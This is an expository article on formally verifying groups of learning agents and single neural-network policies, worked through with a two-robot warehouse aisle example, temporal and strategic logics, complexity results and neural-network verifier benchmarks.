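# Verifying systems of learning agents and teaching agents about human behaviour

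## Learning agents in use and the two questions they raise

In computer science, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A learning agent also changes how it acts based on experience. Driverless cars, warehouse robots, software that sets prices and assistants that book travel are all agents, and many of them get their skill more from learning than from rules written by a programmer. They seldom act alone. A driverless car shares the road with people and other driverless cars, and a pricing program competes with those of rival sellers.

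The use of learning agents raises two research problems. The first is how to prove in advance that a group of them will behave as required. The second is how an agent can learn what the people around it do, want and expect. Neither has a general solution. The problems overlap wherever agents and people share a space, because a proof about the agents' behaviour there has to assume something about the people.

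### One agent, then several

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and reinforcement learning does so by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and a learning rule shifts the policy toward actions that brought more reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so training aims to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

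For one agent in surroundings whose rules never change, this rests on solid theory. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, set out a well-known method, Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s of the world, of the total reward to expect after that action. When the action brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, the learning rule corrects the entry:

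Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions b available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The table converges to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof assumes a stationary environment, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome probabilities.

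A second learner breaks that condition. For example, two warehouse robots, A and B, arrive at opposite ends of an aisle wide enough for only one. Each can go or wait. They collide if both go, and neither makes progress if both wait. Occasionally, a human worker crosses the aisle on foot.

The usual model for such an encounter is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function T(s, a, s′) and one reward function Rᵢ per agent. The letter a now stands for the joint action, the list of what all the agents do at once, and T gives the probability that this joint action in state s leads to state s′. In the aisle, the state records where each robot stands and whether the worker is in the way. The transition probabilities include the chance that the worker steps in. Leaving the worker out for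 the moment, suppose that a robot earns 1 for passing through alone, 0 for waiting and −10 for a collision. One round then looks like this, with A's reward first:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A's best choice depends on what B does. If B goes with probability p, A earns an average of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, by going and 0 by waiting. Going is better than waiting only when p is below 1/11. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The aisle example has three equilibria: A goes and B waits, B goes and A waits, or each robot goes with probability 1/11.

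That last equilibrium is a poor way to run a warehouse, because the robots collide in one round out of 121 and both stand still in 100 out of 121. Neither could do better by changing its own policy, but that is a fact about incentives, and a safety engineer needs to know something else. Equilibrium also describes people poorly. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite several experiments in which human players did not usually act as the theory prescribes.

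### When everyone learns at once

Suppose both robots learn by the rule above, with each meeting treated as a single round. Each has so far met only partners that waited, so its estimate is 1 for going and 0 for waiting. Both go and they crash, because each robot's estimates were accurate for partners that wait, but its current partner has also learned to go. With α at one half, each estimate for going falls to 1 + ½(−10 − 1) = −4.5. At the next meeting both wait, and they will keep waiting until one of them happens to try going again.

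This is non-stationarity, where an agent's situation changes because the other agents change how they act. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that an agent's best policy depends on everyone else's policies. When those change, the policy it should learn changes too, and guarantees proved for a single agent no longer hold. They sort the available methods into five groups by how they treat the other agents. The simplest methods ignore them, as the two robots did. Others discard old experience to track recent behaviour, or prepare responses to a fixed set of opponent types. The most elaborate build a model of the opponent, or even of the opponent's own model of them. If the other agents do not learn, the problem disappears and single-agent methods suffice.

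A common way to get there is central training followed by separate execution. During training, usually in simulation, the learning rule has access to what every agent observes and does. In use, each agent acts only on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022), from a research group at the University of Edinburgh, describes one example, the group's LIAM method. LIAM learns to represent a partner's behaviour from the recorded movements of all agents, and afterwards builds that representation from one agent's own record. In the aisle example, central training could teach the robots that A goes first. The engineers then freeze both policies, and each robot becomes a fixed part of the other's surroundings.

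This works between robots that trained together. Ahmed and colleagues note that robots from different manufacturers may have no opportunity to train together. The worker did not take part in the training either.

### What is in use, and what still learns

An engineer can examine a frozen policy as it is, but anyone vouching for a policy that is still learning also has to vouch for whatever the learning rule may turn it into. So it matters which kind is in use, and companies' public statements are a poor guide to that.

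Driverless cars are the most visible case. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities and provided 15 million rides in 2025, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In September 2026 it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The fleet has roughly 4,000 cars. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Cars in a fleet of that size will often meet one another, so their joint behaviour starts to matter as well as each car's own.

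Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's driving software, the Waymo Driver, as "constantly learning". In the process described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), reinforcement learning takes place in a simulator. A second program flags poor driving in records from real roads, and developers turn those cases into training data with better alternatives. The improved Driver reaches the road only after further simulation and a safety review. On this account, the software learns between releases, and a car in traffic runs a fixed policy.

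Personal agents have spread faster. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's assistant, in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse reads email, books travel, negotiates, makes payments, and keeps working after the user closes the app (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, also complete tasks unprompted. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reported on 2 December 2026 that OpenAI had made Dots available on a lower subscription tier.

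Muse and Dots probably both combine a frozen policy with a growing store of notes. Muse remembers a user's preferences from one session to the next, which looks like learning. But it runs on Muse Spark, a model Meta had already trained, and users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models. The opt-out suggests that training is separate from remembering. Dots also run on an existing model, GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

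A frozen policy of this sort can still behave differently from week to week. A simple example from game theory is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The strategy never changes, but after the first move its actions depend entirely on the other player. An agent with a long memory also responds to what has happened before, but it can draw on far more than one move, so anyone who checks it has to consider every memory it might come to hold.

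Ahmed and colleagues work on warehouses with an industrial partner, Dematic/KION, and have released a simulator in which robots fetch and deliver goods. Learning is hard in this setting because rewards are rare, robots can collide and each delivery takes many steps. A fleet trained this way would normally enter service with frozen policies, though an operator could leave the learning rule running. Similarly, a seller can fit a pricing rule to last year's sales and leave it unchanged, or run a program that keeps adjusting to each day's sales and to rivals' prices, in which case non-stationarity is routine.

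### Testing, verification and monitoring

There are three ways to gain confidence in such systems, and people often use the word "verify" for all of them.

Testing means running the system and observing what happens. Suppose the two robots complete 10,000 simulated meetings without a collision. If the meetings are independent, that supports, with 95% confidence, a collision rate below about 3 in 10,000. For a fleet with a million meetings a day, that rate would still allow up to about 300 collisions a day. The figure also holds only if the simulated meetings resemble real ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns against replaying recorded traffic for this reason, since the recorded cars do not react to what the Waymo Driver does. Waymo instead tests in closed loop, with simulated traffic that responds, so the result depends on how well the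 simulated drivers imitate real ones.

Verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets a specification, either in every case the model covers or with a stated probability. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The aisle has only a few states and four joint actions, so a computer can check them all. A neural network that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs for that. The proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

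Monitoring means checking the agent while it works. Waymo's cars have a separate layer that compares each planned path with physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if the plan breaks one. Muse has a similar system called Sentinel, which sits between the agent and the internet. By Constantin's account, it lets low-risk tasks through and pauses for approval before anything consequential. Monitoring doesn't require understanding how the policy works, which is a great practical advantage. But a monitor checks only one agent's plan at a time. If both warehouse robots have a monitor that forbids entering the aisle while another robot stands at the far end, they will never collide there, but if they are waiting at opposite ends, neither will ever move.

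### The two questions, and why neither answers the other

The first question is how to prove that a group of learning agents will behave as required. Suppose the warehouse engineers prove that, for every position of the two robots, A has priority and B enters only after A has left. Then the worker steps out in front of A. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this situation because its model didn't include the worker.

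The engineers could add a worker who may do anything. That assumption is safe but useless in practice, because such a worker could step within a robot's braking distance at any moment, so the robots could provably avoid hitting anyone only by staying parked. To get both a proof and a working warehouse, the engineers must assume something narrower, for instance that workers do not step in front of a moving robot. They cannot establish that by reasoning about robots, because it depends on how workers behave.

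The second question is how an agent can learn such facts, which include what the worker does, wants and expects. She crosses the aisle, mostly at the end of a shift. She may want the robots to hurry with her parcels, or to keep out of her way. She may also expect that a robot that has slowed down has detected her. An agent could predict every crossing and still be wrong about what she wants and expects.

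Even complete success here would leave the first question open. If both robots had a perfect forecast of the worker's movements, they could still collide. Each would wait at its end of the aisle while she crossed, and both would set off the moment she left. A less accurate forecast might prevent the collision by making one robot start late.

The same gap appears in a real system from driving research. Goal Recognition with Interpretable Trees infers where another car is heading by running its movements through decision trees, which are short sequences of simple tests. Ahmed and colleagues report that the trees are simple enough to translate into logic, so an automated solver can verify their properties. They also report that a deep-learning method predicted drivers' goals slightly more accurately in some scenarios. The solver can establish what the trees compute, but checking whether drivers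 go where the trees predict requires data.

The worker is learning too. After a month among robots that have always stopped for her, she may no longer look before she crosses. The engineers' proof assumes that workers do not step in front of a moving robot. That was true when they wrote it, but the robots' good record can make it false.

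## What it means for a group of agents to behave correctly

A proof about the two warehouse robots covers only the requirement the engineers wrote down. "The robots share the aisle safely" might mean that they never collide, that they rarely collide, or that robot A can avoid a collision even if robot B misbehaves. A pair of robots can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Logicians have developed notations that distinguish these requirements and algorithms that check whether a model of the system meets each one.

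### Six requirements for one aisle

The simplest of these algorithms need a model with a finite number of states, and a coarse one will do for the aisle. Each robot is at its own end, inside the aisle, or through to the other side. At each step, a robot at its end goes or waits, and a robot inside drives out. If both enter together, or one enters while the other is still inside, they crash and stay there. Without the worker, this gives nine joint states:

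| State | Robot A | Robot B | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at its end | at its end | 1, 2, 3, crash |
| 2 | inside | at its end | 4, crash |
| 3 | at its end | inside | 5, crash |
| 4 | through | at its end | 4, 6 |
| 5 | at its end | through | 5, 7 |
| 6 | through | inside | 8 |
| 7 | inside | through | 8 |
| 8 | through | through | 8 |
| crash | inside | inside | crash |

A run is an endless sequence of states that follows these moves. If A goes first and B follows, the run is 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8 and so on. Engineers can write requirements as formulas about runs:

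| Kind | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The robots never crash | G ¬crash |
| Liveness | Each robot gets through at some point | F through(A) ∧ F through(B) |
| Probability | The chance of ever crashing is below 1% | P<0.01 [F crash] |
| Knowledge | A enters only if it knows the aisle is free | G (enters(A) → Kₐ free) |
| Strategic ability | A can prevent a crash whatever B does | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash |
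| Equilibrium | The robots never crash if each one's policy is a best response to the other's | G ¬crash holds on the run of every Nash equilibrium |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run at a time, using G for "at every step from now on" and F for "now or at some later step". A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds ∀ for "on every run from here" and ∃ for "on some run from here", so ∃F crash means that a crash is possible.

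A finite record can show a safety violation, because the robots crash at a particular step. It cannot show that a robot will never get through, since the robot might start moving a minute later. Engineers who want to catch delays by testing or monitoring therefore set a deadline. A requirement to get through within 60 steps is a safety requirement, because a 60-step record can show that a robot has broken it.

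Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces ∀ and ∃ with a threshold on probability, such as a 1% limit on the chance of ever crashing. In the equilibrium where each robot goes with probability 1/11, the chance of a crash in a single round is 1/121, which is below 1%. The chance of ever crashing is higher because the robots try again whenever both wait. If a robot always waits when it finds the aisle occupied, this chance x satisfies x = 1/121 + (100/121)x, so x is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the robots fail the requirement in the table. PCTL model checkers solve equations of this kind, with one unknown per state.

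The answer is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. If both robots go with the same probability p, the chance of a crash is p/(2 − p). An engineer who knows only that p lies between 1/11 and 1/5 can guarantee only that the chance of a crash is at most 1 in 9. Models learned from data always have errors in their probabilities. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends model checking to uncertain probabilities for agents that see only part of the state.

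In the knowledge requirement, an agent "knows" a fact in some state if the fact holds in every state that looks the same to the agent. Suppose A's sensor covers only the near half of the aisle. An empty aisle then looks the same as one with B in the far half, so even when the aisle is free, A cannot know this without a message from B. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two robots that push a carriage between three positions. One robot sees only the colour of the floor and the other only its texture. In one position, neither robot knows where the carriage is, but they would know if they shared what they see.

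The double brackets come from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* for systems whose parts make separate choices. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ followed by a requirement means that the agents in coalition C have a joint policy that meets the requirement whatever everyone else does. Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference from CTL with processors that share a memory. Engineers had used a CTL formula to check that no processor could be permanently locked out, but it showed only that a processor could get access if all the others cooperated, while the ATL version guarantees access even if they don't.

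### Checking the aisle by hand

Model checking automatically decides whether a model satisfies a formula. For example, the formula ∃F crash means "a crash is possible". To check it, the algorithm marks the crash state, then makes repeated passes, marking every state that has a move into a marked state, until a pass adds nothing. The first pass marks states 1, 2 and 3, which each have a move into the crash state. No unmarked state leads to any of those three, so the second pass adds nothing. The robots start in state 1, which is marked, so they can crash.

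That result applies to robots that may do anything. Now suppose the engineers freeze a joint policy in which A goes first, B enters only once A is through, and A waits if it ever finds B inside. State 1 then leads only to state 2, state 2 only to state 4, and state 3 only to state 5. No other state now leads to the crash state, so the algorithm marks only that state and stops. This proves that the policy is safe on every run, however long.

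For ATL, the backward step has to allow for opponents. To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash, the algorithm starts with the eight crash-free states and discards any from which A cannot ensure that the next state is also in the set. It discards state 2, because A is inside and B may drive in. It keeps state 1, because A can wait, which leads to state 1 or 3. A second pass discards nothing, so A can prevent a crash on its own by letting B go first.

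To check whether A can guarantee that it eventually gets through, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F through(A), the algorithm starts with states 4, 6 and 8, where A is through, and repeatedly adds states from which A can force the system into the set. It adds state 7, then 5, then 3, but never state 1, because there B may wait if A waits and go if A goes. So A alone can guarantee safety but not progress, while the two robots together can guarantee both. Similarly, in Jamroga and Penczek's carriage example, a robot that sees everything can keep the carriage out of a given position, but cannot bring it to a given position without the other robot's help.

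### How the cost grows

Checking a formula on a model this small takes very little computation. For CTL, and for ATL if the agents see the whole state, the time is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. For LTL, the time grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but formulas are usually short.

The size of the model is a problem. With three positions per robot, k robots have 3ᵏ joint states, so ten robots have 59,049, twenty have about 3.5 billion, and forty have about 12 billion billion. The number of joint actions in each state also grows exponentially. This is called the state explosion problem, and it arises even if every robot is simple. It can also arise without adding robots, since each yes-or-no variable in the description of a system can double the number of states.

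Practical tools store a whole set of states as a logical formula or a compact diagram, and carry out the backward steps on that instead of listing states one by one. This often works well, but in the worst case, checking ATL still takes time exponential in the length of the short system description that an engineer writes, even for agents that see the whole state (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026, *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*).

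### Partial views and memory

Real robots do not see the whole state, which limits what they can guarantee. In the carriage example, a robot with a full view can keep the carriage out of position 1 by waiting in position 0 and pushing in position 2. A robot that sees only the colour of the floor cannot tell positions 0 and 2 apart, so it must do the same thing in both. If it always waits, the other robot can push the carriage into position 1, and if it always pushes, it may put the carriage there itself.

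The backward algorithm does not work when agents have a partial view, because it picks the best action for each state separately. An agent must make the same choice in every state that looks the same to it, so the checker has to consider whole policies. It guesses a policy, removes the moves that the policy rules out, and checks what remains with the CTL method. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations that an agent can tell apart.

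Jamroga and Penczek give the worst-case complexity for models that list every state and move. ATL* is a more expressive version of ATL that allows any LTL formula after the double brackets, such as G ¬crash ∧ F through(A).

| | Full view, no memory | Full view, perfect recall | Partial view, no memory | Partial view, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ATL** | P | P | Δ₂ᴾ | undecidable |
| **ATL\*** | PSPACE | 2EXPTIME | PSPACE | undecidable |

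P means the time grows as a polynomial in the size of the input. Δ₂ᴾ means polynomial time with the help of a solver for hard search problems such as Boolean satisfiability. PSPACE means polynomial memory, though possibly exponential time. 2EXPTIME means doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. For a partial view without memory, He and colleagues show that both logics become far harder when the input is a short description. They also correct an earlier result that underestimated the complexity.

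*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) proves that whether a group of agents can achieve a goal together is undecidable when they have partial views and remember everything they have seen. This means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Researchers had repeated this result for years based on an unpublished argument. The paper shows how to turn any computer program into a game in which two such agents cooperate against a third. The two can keep the game in "ok" states forever exactly if the program never halts. An agent must act the same way after any two histories that look the same to it, and the construction uses this to pass information from one cell of the program's memory to the next. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide for every such game whether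 the two agents can succeed. Staying in "ok" states is a basic safety requirement, so the problem is undecidable even for requirements this simple.

Several restrictions make the problem decidable. For a coalition of one agent, it can be decided in exponential time. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that it is also decidable if the agents' views form a hierarchy, with each agent seeing at least as much as the next. Engineers can also limit how much an agent remembers, as any real computer does.

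The difficulty also depends on what the engineers are asking. The table shows how hard it is to find out whether a suitable joint policy exists. If the robots already have frozen policies with limited memory, the engineers only need to check those policies. This is ordinary model checking, and the main obstacle is state explosion. If the policies are neural networks, they also have too many possible inputs to check one by one.

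### Agents with goals of their own

ATL treats everyone outside the coalition as a possible enemy, which brings back the problem of the worker who might do anything. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car. If all the other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the best policy is to keep the car locked in a garage.

Rational verification assumes that agents pursue their own goals rather than act as an enemy. This suits systems whose agents have different owners, such as robots from rival manufacturers, where no single specification covers everyone. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) argues that checking every possible run can be too strict, since some runs would never result from rational choices. Rational verification checks only the runs that come from a Nash equilibrium. It can check whether at least one equilibrium meets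 the requirement or whether all of them do. A safety engineer normally needs the second check, because nobody may be able to choose which equilibrium the agents settle into.

In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) give each agent an LTL formula as its goal. An agent prefers any run that satisfies its goal to any run that doesn't, and is otherwise indifferent. Deciding whether some equilibrium meets an LTL requirement is then 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. The result holds even if the input lists every state, so state explosion is not the cause.

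Simpler goals make the problem much easier. Gutierrez and colleagues study a restricted form called GR(1), in which every formula says "if these things happen again and again, then those things happen again and again". If the agents' goals and the requirement both take this form, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. If the requirement can be any LTL formula, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is also PSPACE-complete if each agent instead aims to maximise its long-run average reward, which is closer to reinforcement learning. Rational verification is undecidable in general when agents have partial views.

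*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies a version of the problem that suits a company controlling only one of the agents, called the leader. The input includes the goals of all the other agents and a description of the policies the leader might follow.

All of this assumes that the agents do play an equilibrium. People often don't, and learning agents may never reach one.

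### Two robots that always wait

Suppose training leaves both robots with the same frozen policy, which is to always wait. This could easily happen. The two learners that crashed in the earlier example both waited afterwards, and freezing their policies then would have made the waiting permanent.

Of the first five requirements in the table, these robots fail only liveness. They never crash, so they meet the safety requirement, and their crash probability is zero. They also never enter the aisle, so they meet the knowledge requirement, which forbids entering without knowing that the aisle is free. The strategic requirement holds too, but it concerns what A could do, not what it does. Even the formula ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F through(A) is true in this warehouse, although no parcel ever moves.

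So a specification needs a liveness requirement that the robots can meet. With the worker back in the model, "each robot gets through at some point" is too strong, since she might stand in the aisle forever. A better version is that if the aisle is clear of people again and again, each robot gets through again and again. This is a GR(1) formula, so the methods that need less computation apply. But the robots could satisfy it by trapping the worker in the aisle, which would make the "if" part false. The engineers would have to add a safety requirement that the robots never block her way out.

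In the nine-state model, a deadlock in which both robots wait forever can be a Nash equilibrium. Mutual waiting was not an equilibrium in the one-round game, because either robot would have gained by going. But in the nine-state model, a robot can react to what the other one does. Suppose that each robot's only goal is to get through, and that each waits at first but drives in if the other enters. Both then wait forever, and neither can do better by changing its policy alone, because the other threatens to drive in. If A sets off, B drives in too and they crash, so A still doesn't get through.

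The threat is not believable, because once A is inside, B would do better to wait one step and then go. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out the deadlock by requiring each policy to be a best response from every point the game could reach. When the robots in the nine-state model don't act at random, no Nash equilibrium ends in a crash. Some Nash equilibria leave both robots stuck, but every subgame-perfect equilibrium gets both through.

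That result applies only to equilibria, and the policies of the two robots that came out of training do not form an equilibrium of either kind. Both robots wait without making any threat, so either could get through by changing its policy. To find the fault, the engineers would have to check the frozen policies directly against the liveness requirement.

### Requirements that resist formulas

A common objection is that the requirements people care about most cannot be formalised. A road authority may want driverless cars to drive considerately, and a warehouse manager may want the same of robots. What counts as considerate depends on custom, the expectations of people nearby and circumstances nobody thought to list. Any formula will allow some inconsiderate behaviour, and training a policy to maximise reward under the formula may well produce it. For example, a warehouse robot that must stay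 two metres from a worker could follow her down an aisle at exactly that distance.

The usual reply is that engineers can forbid particular harms without defining consideration. They could require a robot never to set off while the worker is in the aisle, to slow to walking pace within three metres of her, and never to block an exit for more than ten seconds. Each requirement is a safety formula. Adding another can only shrink the set of permitted runs, so a proof that the robots obey all three is still useful even if the list is incomplete.

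The reply is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than "the robots are considerate". The proof rules out three known harms and doesn't cover a fourth that nobody wrote down. Requirements are also more likely to conflict as the list grows. For example, a robot standing in a doorway when the worker enters the aisle must either block the exit or start moving while she is in the aisle. Before anyone builds the system, a model checker can look for such conflicts in formal requirements by testing whether any joint policy satisfies them all.

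Some requirements can't be checked from positions and times alone. The manager might add that a robot must never startle the worker. The engineers can write this as G ¬startled, but to check it they need a model of when she is startled, which depends on what she expects the robot to do.

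## Checking a single trained network

The proof that the warehouse robots' frozen policies never cause a crash relied on simple rules, such as A waiting if it finds B inside the aisle. If A's policy is a neural network that reads sensor values, someone has to check that the network follows that rule. Existing tools do this by proving that a property holds for a whole set of inputs at once.

### The step-wise problem

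*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies these tools by whether they check one decision or many, whether their answers are certain or probabilistic, and how strong a guarantee they give. The most mature tools check one decision at a time, which the survey calls step-wise verification. An engineer supplies a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and the tool checks whether any input x in X gives an output f(x) in Y.

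Suppose A's network turns distance readings into two scores, one for going and one for waiting, and A takes the action with the higher score. X could contain every reading the sensor could give, within its margin of error, when B is in the aisle. Y would contain every pair of scores in which going scores at least as high as waiting. If no input in X gives an output in Y, A always waits when B is in the aisle, provided the sensor error stays within the assumed margin.

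### Why the problem is hard

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. If an engineer knew which ReLUs were on, they could treat the network as a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

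No known method avoids this growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any 3-SAT puzzle into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to find yes-or-no values that make every clause true. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

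y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the engineer declares n the forbidden output. Any input that produces this output is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does.

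The inputs could also be fractions, so the proof needs extra ReLUs that force each input to be 0 or 1. The construction that Katz and colleagues published for this wrongly accepts x = 0.5 as well. Requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½ works, because the left side is the distance between x and ½, so only 0 and 1 satisfy the equation. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in the original proof and shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

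Counting the bad inputs is harder still. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out that each solution of the puzzle matches exactly one bad input, so counting the bad inputs also counts the solutions. Counting solutions is the standard example of a #P-complete problem, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting. For a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, they count 8,951 bad inputs out of 10,201, or 87.7%. They suggest reading such a percentage as the probability of a violation, which is correct only if every input is equally likely. A robot gets some sensor readings more often than others.

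### Computing with ranges

Most verifiers work with ranges of values. This tiny network has one input, x, between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This layer-by-layer calculation is called bound propagation. The true range of y is only [0, 1], because y is the absolute value of x. The calculated range is too wide because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

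A range that is too wide can still support a proof. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if the enlarged set of outputs satisfies a property, the network does too. The network is safe if the enlarged set does not touch the forbidden set, and it violates the specification if the enlarged set lies entirely inside the forbidden set. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive.

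| Forbidden outputs | Position of the computed range [0, 2] | Result |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 3 | entirely outside | safe |
| y < 3 | entirely inside | violated |
| y ≥ 1.5 | partly inside | inconclusive |

The network in the last row is in fact safe, since y never exceeds 1 and so cannot reach 1.5. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 proves this. When x is in [−1, 0], the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs a value in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 1]. The same holds for x in [0, 1], with the roles of the ReLUs swapped.

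Branch-and-bound repeats this step, splitting every piece that is still inconclusive. If the specification forbids y ≥ 0.9 instead, both halves are inconclusive, but further splitting can isolate the inputs from 0.9 to 1. Their outputs are all forbidden, so the network violates the specification. Many tools first look for a single bad input, such as x = 0.95, because one is enough to prove a violation. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this falsification and class it as a weaker check than verification, since failing to find a bad input doesn't prove that none exists.

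A verifier can also get tighter ranges by recording how each value depends on x. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, while ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives the exact range [0, 1] without splitting. Many verifiers track such dependencies with zonotopes, a type of geometric shape. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), zonotopes offer a good trade-off between speed and precision. They still lose some precision at each ReLU that could be either on or off, so the leading tools combine such bounds with splitting. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

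### How far the tools have come

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that use the speeds and courses of two aircraft to advise whether to turn. The verifier proved, for example, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. It also found an input for which a network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to reproduce.

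Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

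A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those problems allowed only a few pixels to change. It solved only 38 of 60 problems on much smaller classifiers, but their creator had designed that set to be difficult. α,β-CROWN had previously failed to find an answer to 18 of those 60 within 1,000 seconds.

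Verifiers also produce wrong answers. The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools were penalised, including the winner, which gave one incorrect answer. Some errors are ordinary software bugs. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on a computer that rounds, and this can change the result near the edge of the forbidden set. In the long term, the organisers want any tool that reports a network as safe to produce a proof that another program can check.

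### Mapping the unsafe inputs

An engineer who finds one bad input to a network will want to find the others, to retrain the network or block it from acting in those situations. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini compare methods for mapping these inputs, which make up the unsafe region. Their four tasks are advising aircraft to climb or descend (VCAS), balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and bringing an aircraft back into formation (Dubins rejoin). The table gives the share of the unsafe region found and the time taken in seconds.

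| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100% in 6,352 | 90.8% in 12.8 | 90.5% in 0.65 | 90.5% in 0.3 |
| CartPole | – | 75.5% in 32.4 | 76.5% in 2 | 76.8% in 4.5 |
| LunarLander | – | 75.1% in 85.4 | 76.5% in 12.2 | 75.6% in 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | – | 78.7% in 656 | 85.0% in 260 | 90.1% in 66 |

On VCAS, the exact method took 1 hour 45 minutes, and the faster methods found about 90% of the unsafe region in under 13 seconds. PREMAP made no errors in what it marked as unsafe, while the two probabilistic methods had error rates of up to 0.5%. These maps are useful for choosing new training data, but they don't show that the rest of the input space is safe, because it contains the unsafe inputs the methods missed.

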